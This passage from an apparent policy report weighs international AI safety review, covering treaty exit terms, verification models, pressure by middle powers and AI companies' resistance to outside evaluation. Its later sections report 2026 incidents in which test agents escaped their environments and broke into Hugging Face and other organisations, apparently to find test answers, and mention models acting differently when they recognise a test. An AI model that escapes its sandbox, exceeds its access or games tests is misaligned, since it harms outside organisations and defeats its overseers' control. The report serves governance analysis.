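Finke puts them in that order of importance, and none of the conditions does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but reaching it doesn't show whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research and in society's preparations is a more accurate guide, but states would find it harder to agree when there had been enough. A year without serious incidents under a cap would be weak evidence that training without the cap was safe.

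Finke thinks a larger gap between the leader and its closest rival would let negotiators put more weight on accuracy and less on verifiability and precedent, provided that the leader mainly wants to reduce the danger. The argument depends mostly on that condition, because a leader that mainly wants to stay ahead would more likely use its stronger position to demand an easier exit.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse, and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

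The draft by Scher and colleagues has no end date. They suggest lifting its limits after safety researchers have spent years successfully solving problems and agree on how to control superintelligence. They also want strong protection against misuse and an internationally monitored development project. The United States and China would both have to approve any relaxation.

Refusal therefore has opposite effects under the two plans. Under the draft, China could keep American developers at the limit indefinitely by refusing to relax it. Under Finke's plan, a country that refused to extend the agreement could probably let it lapse. An American government would find Finke's default much easier to accept, but the other signatories would have less reason to trust it. Finke also warns that developers who expected the cap to expire could spend its last months preparing to race.

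The terms for leaving early differ just as much. Finke proposes four months' notice because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about that long. Signatories would then have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Almost three-quarters of the 86 treaties in a study that Finke cites had longer notice periods. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice and make the departing country either destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or put them under the council's control. The country would still face sabotage or attack if it then tried to build superintelligence.

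A country with a seven-month lead would have little reason to use such an exit, because it would lose both its lead and its chips. The prospect of that loss discourages countries from abandoning the draft, but also from signing it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the terms go beyond what they found in earlier treaties.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let North Korea withdraw even though inspectors had found good reason for suspicion, which shows why exit terms are a concern. In 1993 the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea then announced that it would leave the treaty, but reversed the decision before the notice period ended. It left in 2003, citing American hostility and an agency resolution, and tested a nuclear weapon three years later.

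A safety review needs less elaborate exit terms than a cap. A hold on one model ends when the developer fixes the fault, so the parties don't have to agree that AI as a whole has become safe. They could also limit each hold to sixty days unless the reviewers showed that the fault remained. A leader would then know roughly how much of its lead it could lose to a wrong finding.

### Whether verification would keep the leader in

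Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement is more stable when the first country to break it gains less of a lead. If governments verify each other's behaviour and respond to violations themselves, a government that detects cheating could resume its own work at once. If the chips enforce the rules automatically, a country that has secretly learned to disable its controls could race ahead while everyone else's chips are still locked.

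They did not compare verified deals with unverified ones, but the same reasoning suggests that an unverified deal would be worse than either, because its members might not learn of a violation until the violator had built up a large lead.

A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Suppose that keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race is worth W and, as in the earlier acceptance condition, losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If q is the chance that the first side to defect wins, and c is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, staying in the agreement is better when

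1 > (1 − c) × q × W

Aarne and Petrie estimate that if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as staying in the agreement, and the first defector has a 75 percent chance of winning, a catastrophe risk of about 10 percent is enough to keep both sides in. The simplified formula gives 11 percent. If fast detection cut the defector's chance of winning to 60 percent, staying in would be better even with no risk of catastrophe. If that chance were 90 percent, the risk would have to exceed 26 percent to keep both sides in.

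Only the last case fits a dominant leader. Verification can stop a cheat from gaining a secret head start, but it can't remove an existing lead. The stability argument therefore better explains why close rivals would keep a deal than why a country far ahead would.

The leader and the follower also want different guarantees. According to Aarne and Petrie, a leader would rather promise not to threaten other states' security, since it could then keep advancing. A follower would rather limit the gap between them, because it might be too weak to bargain by the time a new technology threatened it. Inspection terms that satisfy one side may not let the other verify what it cares about.

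A more direct objection is that inspection can help the follower catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead and the risk of leaked secrets among the drawbacks of their own plan. Developers would have to show inspectors the code and data for medium-sized training runs. Inspectors could not remove storage devices, and countries would not get models they had not trained. But the technical body would pass all the compliance information it collected, unfiltered, to Washington and Beijing. A rival could learn which methods were worth copying even from a summary.

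If a follower learned a leader's methods through inspection, a cap on training would limit the damage, because the follower could not use what it learned in a larger training run while the agreement lasted. Under a safety review without a cap, a Chinese developer that learned an American method could start using it the next day. Review is less restrictive for a leader than a cap in most respects, but it gives the leader more reason to worry about what inspectors see.

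The leader would also learn about its rival, which might be worth the exposure if it feared the rival had a secret project. Sealed tests would reduce the exposure further once they could withstand attacks by states. But the leader can try to protect itself without a treaty. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that international cooperation might be unnecessary, at least in the short term, if the United States kept its lead through chip export controls and strong security for model weights. It could then regulate its own developers without letting foreign inspectors in.

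Better terms would therefore remove some good reasons for refusing review without giving the leader a reason to want it. Baker and colleagues suggest one possible reward. If inspectors could verify how foreign buyers used American chips, the United States might replace some of its broad export bans with rules on use, and American companies could sell more. But those inspectors would be checking the buyers, so the United States could gain this benefit without submitting any of its own models to review.

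## Whether other states can pressure the leader or proceed without it

If the leader refuses even good terms, other states can set up a review without it or try to pressure it to accept. States have made agreements without great powers before, on landmines, war crimes and nuclear weapons. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects any new or restored international order to come from middle powers, regional institutions, and networks of officials, companies and campaigners, if one comes at all.

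### How a strong state changes the others' choices

States often join an international institution because they expect to gain from it, but they may also join to avoid a loss. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon*, Gruber (1999) argued that Mexico and Canada joined the North American Free Trade Agreement even though their governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" it. They joined because they feared their neighbours would go ahead without them, not because anyone coerced them.

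Suppose a country gets 10 from trade under the existing rules. A stronger neighbour then makes a deal with someone else, and the country's exporters lose customers, which leaves it with 6. Joining the deal would give it 8, so it joins. Its signature looks voluntary, but it would have preferred the old rules and joined only because the neighbour was able to take them away.

States that lose from such a deal may try to undo it later. Gruber (2003), in *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations*, suggested that this is why many institutions have loose terms, which the losers can revise or reinterpret to make membership less burdensome. Richard Rosecrance's review of the book, *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, praised its insights into why states join but disagreed with its explanation for the growing number and strength of institutions.

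In AI, the United States is in a better position to use this kind of power than other states are to use it against the United States. It could offer chips and models only to countries that accept American security rules, and even countries that would prefer a UN agency might accept. To pressure the United States in the same way, other states would have to make staying out of review worse for it than being reviewed.

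*Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* (Voeten 2001) uses game theory to study a superpower that can act without the Security Council. It finds that being able to act alone helps the superpower get agreements that another member would otherwise veto, though usually not exactly the agreements it wants.

For example, imagine the Council is deciding how strictly to inspect a third country's AI project, on a scale from 0 to 10. There are no inspections yet, so the starting point is 0. The United States wants 10 and China wants 2. China will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as close to its preference as 0 is. Now suppose the United States can impose a 10 by itself, but acting alone would hurt it as much as a 3-point move away from its preference. It will no longer accept less than 7, and China would rather have a 7 than a 10. The two can now agree on something between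 7 and 10, and the vote may well be unanimous.

Good Authority's *All this has happened before … and it will happen again* (2013) applied Voeten's argument to Syria. The United States had threatened air strikes over the Syrian government's use of chemical weapons, and Russia then agreed to a weapons-removal plan that would go to the Council. But Voeten also found that doubts about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that everyone would have preferred to avoid.

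In Voeten's model, a superpower wants the Security Council to act, and its outside option is to go to war without the Council's approval. An AI leader that wants to avoid review can simply refuse to take part, which is much easier than fighting a war. Other states can bargain with the leader only if they also have an outside option.

### Treaties without the great powers

In 1996 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on especially inhumane weapons, tightened its rules on landmines but did not ban them. The CCW works by consensus, so Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one outside it. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997 and asked for an exception for mines in Korea. The others refused, and 122 states signed the ban treaty that December without the United States, Russia, China or India.

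The United States then behaved for many years almost as if it had joined. It hardly used antipersonnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2014 Barack Obama limited their use to the Korean Peninsula. The treaty wasn't the only cause, since the United States had already stopped exporting these mines in 1992. The restraint was also easy to reverse. Donald Trump lifted Obama's limits in 2020, and Joe Biden restored them in 2022 but approved antipersonnel mines for Ukraine in 2024.

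The landmine ban looks like a less convincing example of successful pressure from willing states than it did in 2021, when Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that such pressure had largely worked. Russia has since laid mines in Ukraine on a huge scale, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

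The International Criminal Court is a closer parallel to AI review because its founders gave it power over citizens of countries that did not join. In 1998, 120 states voted for its statute and seven voted against, including the United States and China. The court can try anyone for war crimes committed on a member's territory, so an American soldier could face trial without the consent of the United States.

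Washington responded in June 2002 by vetoing the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia and threatening other peacekeeping operations. Two weeks later the Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 1422, which asked the court to take no action for a year against personnel from non-member states over their conduct in UN operations. The Council renewed the exemption in June 2003, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. This roughly fits Voeten's theory, because the other members preferred an exemption they disliked to losing the peacekeepers.

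In 2004, after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, the United States could not find enough votes in the UN Security Council to renew its peacekeepers' exemption from the International Criminal Court again, and it withdrew its draft resolution. By then it was also obtaining bilateral agreements from other countries not to hand Americans over to the court. About a hundred countries eventually signed, and the United States cut military aid to some court members that refused.

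The United States has helped the International Criminal Court when other countries were the target. In 2005 it let the UN Security Council refer the killings in Darfur to the court, once the text exempted personnel from non-member states other than Sudan. But in 2025 it imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges over cases involving Israel and American forces in Afghanistan. The court hasn't changed how Russia fights in Ukraine, though Vladimir Putin skipped a 2023 summit in South Africa after the court issued a warrant for his arrest. Mongolia, which is also a member, didn't arrest him when he visited the next year.

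The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 had the least effect. The General Assembly started the talks by majority vote, and 122 states adopted the treaty, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. None has joined or reduced its arsenal because of the treaty, and China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2017. The treaty did lead some banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, but this is a small result.

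| Treaty | Major powers outside | Change in their conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine ban, 1997 | United States, Russia, China, India | The United States mostly stopped using mines, though with reversals. Russia did not. |
| International Criminal Court, 1998 | United States, Russia, China, India | The United States sought exemptions and later punished court officials. Putin has limited some of his travel. |
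| Nuclear ban, 2017 | All nine nuclear-armed states | No visible change in their weapons policies |

The powers that stayed out of these treaties seem to have changed their conduct most when they had little to give up. American forces had other weapons that could do much of what mines did, but no nuclear power thought it had a substitute for its nuclear weapons. An AI leader would probably also see its best models as hard to replace.

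AI review also depends on the leader's cooperation in a way that bans do not. A country can destroy its own landmines whatever the United States does, but countries without frontier models have none to review unless the leader gives them access. A treaty could partly solve this by applying wherever people use a model, much as the International Criminal Court has jurisdiction over crimes committed in member countries, even by citizens of non-members. An American developer would then have to pass review before selling to customers in member countries. The United States might campaign against such a treaty, as it has against the court.

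### The autonomous-weapons talks of November 2026

Since 2014, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In 2021 most members wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for blocking negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

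The members tried again at a conference in Geneva that opened on 16 November 2026. An Irish-led group of 50 states proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which relays a Guardian report.

Under the consensus rule, any one of the 128 parties can block a decision, even on procedure, where permanent members of the UN Security Council have no veto. Russia used the rule on the first day, when it objected to letting observers such as the European Union and campaign groups take part in the debate. The dispute pushed much of the week's work into closed informal meetings, as reported in *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus* (AFP, on HeadTopics). Russia had done much the same in 2024, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s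 objections to civil society* (2024).

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended on 21 November. The states agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may contain no legal obligations, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). They have until 2028 to do so, according to the Associated Press report *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (WFTV). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that others might see it less favorably.

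Russia was the most obstructive, but reports differ on how many other countries also opposed negotiations. One diplomat told AFP that only one delegation was actively opposing them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, replied that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, also listed the United States and Israel as opponents. According to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, had looked for a consensus text. A country that dislikes a treaty has less need to obstruct talks openly when another country is already blocking it.

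Antena 3 also lists France and Germany among the military powers that resisted a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Yet France and Germany had backed the Irish-led call in October. They may have wanted negotiations but not a binding result, or one of the reports may be wrong. The German and Japanese positions matter for AI review because any pressure campaign would need the parts of the chip industry that those two countries supply.

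China expressed support for a new protocol, or at least willingness to accept one. It risked little by doing so because other countries were opposed, as is also the case with its support for UN oversight of AI.

### Where supporters of a weapons treaty may go next

Supporters can keep working in the CCW until 2028, but Russia will still be able to block the result. The CCW last agreed to restrict a weapon in 1996, though it adopted rules on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003. Supporters could instead hold their own conference, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, or ask the General Assembly to start negotiations by majority vote, as it did for the nuclear weapons ban.

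After the talks failed in 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw moving them as the best opportunity in years, because a handful of states could not block a treaty elsewhere. Five years later, the talks are still in Geneva. One reason may be that supporters want the countries with the weapons to take part. After the latest talks, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch said that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and rejected an American proposal to spend five years on the mandate, according to the Ukrainian outlet RBC-Ukraine.

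A treaty negotiated elsewhere could stop its members from buying or selling the weapons, and might make other countries more reluctant to use them. Russia would probably carry on as before. Ukraine, which expressed support for a new protocol, would have to decide whether to give up weapons that its enemy was keeping.

### Chips, markets and people

The strongest means of pressure on an AI leader is the chip supply chain. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on German optics. Japanese companies make many of the other tools and chemicals used in chipmaking, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Together, these countries could greatly slow American AI development.

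But American developers get most of their chips from factories in Taiwan, so the Netherlands would have to withhold ASML's machines from Taiwan to put pressure on them, and Taiwan would be hurt first. The factories could keep using the machines they already have, at least until they needed spare parts, and developers would keep the chips they had already bought. Withholding South Korean memory would work faster, but South Korea relies on American troops for its defence. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington leverage over the company. So far, governments have mostly used this supply chain to help the United States restrict China.

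Market access would be easier to use as leverage. Suppose a new model would earn its developer $10 billion, $3 billion of it in countries that require review, and a two-month hold would cost a tenth of sales wherever it applies.

| The developer's choice | Lost sales |
|---|---|
| Release everywhere else at once and wait for review in the member countries | $0.3 billion |
| Hold the model back worldwide until it passes | $1 billion |
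| Refuse review and leave the member countries' markets | $3 billion |

The developer would choose the first option, so the reviewers would be testing a model that Americans were already using. The members could prevent this by refusing to admit any model released anywhere before review. The developer would then do better to hold the model back worldwide than to leave, unless its own government forbade it to cooperate.

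Researchers disagree about how far one market's rules affect what AI companies do elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports both sides. One side argues that strict European rules need not change anything elsewhere, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and give European customers extra paperwork. The other argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, and that making a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second argument is stronger for safeguards trained into a model than for delayed releases, which developers can easily limit to one market.

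Most middle powers have not used the legal authority they already have. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions required developers to have their models evaluated. Almost every evaluation body in the sample also lacked the power to act on its findings. Countries asking Washington to accept binding review would have a stronger case if they required it themselves.

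Governments get less bargaining power from talent. Many researchers at American companies come from abroad, but their home countries can't order them back. Those countries can offer researchers money, computing power and easier visas, which might slowly build up their own industries and evaluation teams. Britain is a partial exception, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and British law applies there.

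### The UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly created the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel assesses the evidence in regular reports. Governments discuss AI at the Dialogue, and companies and other groups also take part. The Assembly scheduled the Dialogue's first two sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The Dialogue has no more power over developers than the panel does, and both deal only with non-military AI.

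The panel may still help with a problem the United States had in 1946, when few people outside General Groves's programme could check his estimates. With their own expert source, governments depend less on what leading companies tell them about the dangers. But the panel has no right to the companies' unpublished results, so it will often know less than they do.

The Dialogue could help persuade developing countries, whose support a UN institution would need. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on an earlier UN agreement on digital technology, said on the podcast *Global Dispatches* that some of these countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them the technology, and had worried about another Non-Proliferation Treaty. She now sees more agreement on the need to manage the risks. The suspicion could easily return if middle powers set up a review that made models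 more expensive or delayed their arrival in poorer countries.

### Whether the pressure would hold

Critics doubt that middle powers could use their advantages together. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that international instruments can't bind an American government that treats control of its AI industry as a strategic necessity. According to Schwab and colleagues, he thinks middle powers would do better to govern how people use AI. Chatham House, a British research institute, thinks meaningful global coordination is blocked for now because private companies hold the data on what models can do, rivalry prevents binding commitments, and institutions can't enforce rules.

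Suppose a threat to withhold chip equipment and components needs five governments, and each has an 80 percent chance of standing firm when the United States retaliates. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five stand firm is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The United States could lower that chance by offering each government a separate deal, as it did with its agreements on the International Criminal Court. A single supplier such as the Netherlands would not need to coordinate with others, but it would face the retaliation alone.

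Some of the countries that a coalition would need also have good reasons not to choose a side. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes South Korea, Singapore and India as "swing states" that delay commitments and align with each great power only on selected issues. This keeps both American and Chinese technology available to them, and publicly threatening either supplier would put that access at risk. Tran sees them gaining influence instead by testing and certifying models for the United States and China, which can't easily verify each other's claims about AI. This role requires technical capability and the trust of both powers. A country could lose that trust by joining a pressure campaign, and even a trusted country could certify only what the two powers agreed to show it.

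American retaliation could be severe. The June order on Anthropic's models showed how quickly Washington can cut off access, and many middle powers also depend on the United States for trade or defence. Retaliation also hurts the United States. Its cuts in military aid to members of the International Criminal Court damaged relations with useful partners, and Congress had ended most of the cuts by 2008. The members that lost aid only had to wait for that reversal, but a coalition trying to stop the release of a dangerous model might have only months to succeed, and its own companies and hospitals would have to go without American AI during that time.

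Chatham House thinks coordination could become feasible after an AI crisis that crosses borders, but only if governments can build on institutions that already exist. Middle powers therefore have a reason to train evaluators and pass their own testing laws now, even if Washington ignores them. After a crisis, governments would have little time to find people who could test a model.

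## How AI companies resist review and when they accept it

Evaluators trained by middle powers could test a model only if its developer gave them access. AI companies have used their control over access, campaign money, lawsuits and threats to leave a market to limit what outsiders can demand of them. But in 2026 some of these companies let outsiders see more of their work after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

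### The break-ins of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July, during an OpenAI test of how well its models could exploit security flaws. An agent found a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look up the answers to the test, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions.

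Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. The models got in through weak passwords or through access points that required no password.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His complaint alleges that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also states that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These self-reported cases are not 80 confirmed attacks. In one case in June, before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI models allegedly took non-public data from Australian government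 websites.

No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. There is some support for this, as Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

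In the complaint, Bonta seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases once, OpenAI's two named entities would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of its size. A court could count violations differently, but the injunctions Bonta wants matter more because they could force OpenAI to change how it tests its models.

### What a company can keep to itself

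Regulators got much of their information about these incidents from the companies. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon in November that the EU's AI Office had received incident reports but had no overall picture. The office had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing, so a regulator can lack information even if nobody is hiding it.

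Companies can also control whom their staff talk to. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report that Formosa Deportiva reposted as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right, inspectors would learn less from interviewing staff, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

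Trade secrets give companies a more defensible reason to withhold information. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to a Reuters report in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Evaluators may need trade secrets to judge a model's risks, so a company acting honestly can still redact the most important evidence.

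### Lobbying and campaign money

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of very expensive models to adopt safety plans and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

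Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, whether or not they were used for anything risky. Lobbying may therefore not have decided the outcome. But asking for a federal law can be an effective way to avoid a state one. Two years later, Formosa Deportiva still described the United States as having no federal push for regulation.

The industry then put money into the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise unlimited sums, said it raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The fund opposes separate AI laws in each state, and the first candidate it set out to defeat was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics.

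Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. The other two sums total more than nine times that amount. All three figures date from early 2026, so they do not show what these groups had spent by election day. Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Because a review treaty would depend on Congress, companies could resist it by supporting candidates who oppose regulation in general.

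### Leaving a market or going to court

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Meta did withhold new models with image capabilities from the EU in 2024, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its main concern was data protection rather than safety testing.

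AI companies have a strong reason to stay in a large market that requires safety review, because waiting for approval would usually cost them far less than giving up all their sales there. A threat to leave may still work if a government fears losing the technology, particularly if domestic companies already depend on it.

A company can resist a rule in court while it continues to sell its products. In December 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argued that the law would expose trade secrets and violate the company's freedom of speech.

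OpenAI also subpoenaed several nonprofits in 2025 during a legal fight with Musk, including Encode, which backed California's next AI safety bill. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, called the subpoena an attempt at intimidation. Whatever OpenAI intended, subpoenas are much more expensive for a small group to answer than for a large company to send.

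### Choosing the evaluators and the standards

A company that accepts a test can still influence who runs it and what counts as passing. This is partly unavoidable, because few people outside the leading companies know how to test their models. But evaluators who depend on the company for money or future access have a reason to be lenient.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside team that works inside the company. The two firms had set up a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own requirements include independence, and it says evaluators should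 hold no equity in the company (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026).

OpenAI's choice of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, raises a similar question about independence. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which may be a sign of independence.

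### Who signed the European code

The European Union's AI Act is the closest existing example of binding review by a body above the state. Twenty-seven governments and the European Parliament agreed on its rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The United States had no vote on the law, but American companies must follow it when they sell models in the EU.

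The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 to show developers how to comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models, and requires them to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

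Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, though Google said it worried that European rules could slow AI development there. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in August 2025.

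The signatures are weaker evidence of willingness than they seem, because a company that refused to sign would still have to obey the law. Signatories could also expect a simpler way to show that they complied, and Meta, which did not sign, could expect more questions. But xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so it probably objected more to other parts of the code than to outside safety checks.

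Meta and xAI signed the White House accord in September 2026, which contains similar ideas about outside review but has no legal force. The simplest explanation is that they objected less to review than to being bound by its results. They may also have found it harder to refuse a request from their own president.

### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from AI developers, evaluate their models, restrict access to them, and fine the developers. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €40 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.2 billion. It might accept that fine to release a model early, but an order to withdraw the model would also end the model's European sales.

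The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). On 11 September, Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. The threat of a recall over particular incidents was new, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

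Virkkunen consulted the Commission's scientific experts on 9 October. On their advice, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their security, outside testing and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico. The companies' voluntary statements had not satisfied the Commission. On 6 November it also asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe.

As of October, the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. In November, the AI Office was analysing the companies' first answers, and Virkkunen still described formal investigations as a possible next step, although some outlets have called this process an investigation. Campaigners were still urging EU leaders to support full enforcement in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

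The Commission may not have the legal power to act on the Hugging Face attack. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on sale, though not tests in real-world conditions. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers disputed whether the Act covered the incidents. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

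If the lawyers are right, the closest thing to binding international review does not cover a model at the stage when the summer's incidents happened. The official's reading would let it apply, but only after a model escaped, so the Commission would have to rely on its general risk-management rules to prevent an escape. Either reading could be challenged in court, and a company that won would have blocked this part of the review without leaving the European market.

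### Outsiders inside the companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial conducted by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

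After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate and report on what had happened. METR later began investigating the incidents at Anthropic.

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, another evaluation group, argued that evaluators need to be present throughout development because tests just before release come too late to catch failures like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo also argued that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, and that some risks depend on how a company monitors its models. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to be an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

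Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Altman said OpenAI would do the same. On 23 September, both men and Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, addressed the UN Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models, and better disclosure of incidents, according to Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*. His summary does not mention them asking for a body that could stop a model's release. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, wants countries to license AI developers and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from their markets.

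### Which promises the companies had kept by December

By 15 October Anthropic had begun to keep its promise, announcing that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Two other evaluators, SecureBio and Faculty (Accenture's AI business), have narrower access. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

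OpenAI had kept its promise only in part. On 16 November it announced agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. OpenAI described the work as a pilot in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will study bad behaviour by models in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. The table compares three of the arrangements for which the parties have published detailed terms.

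| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Close to an employee's, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Agreed questions, models and periods, and staff chosen by OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and many past records |
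| Publication | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

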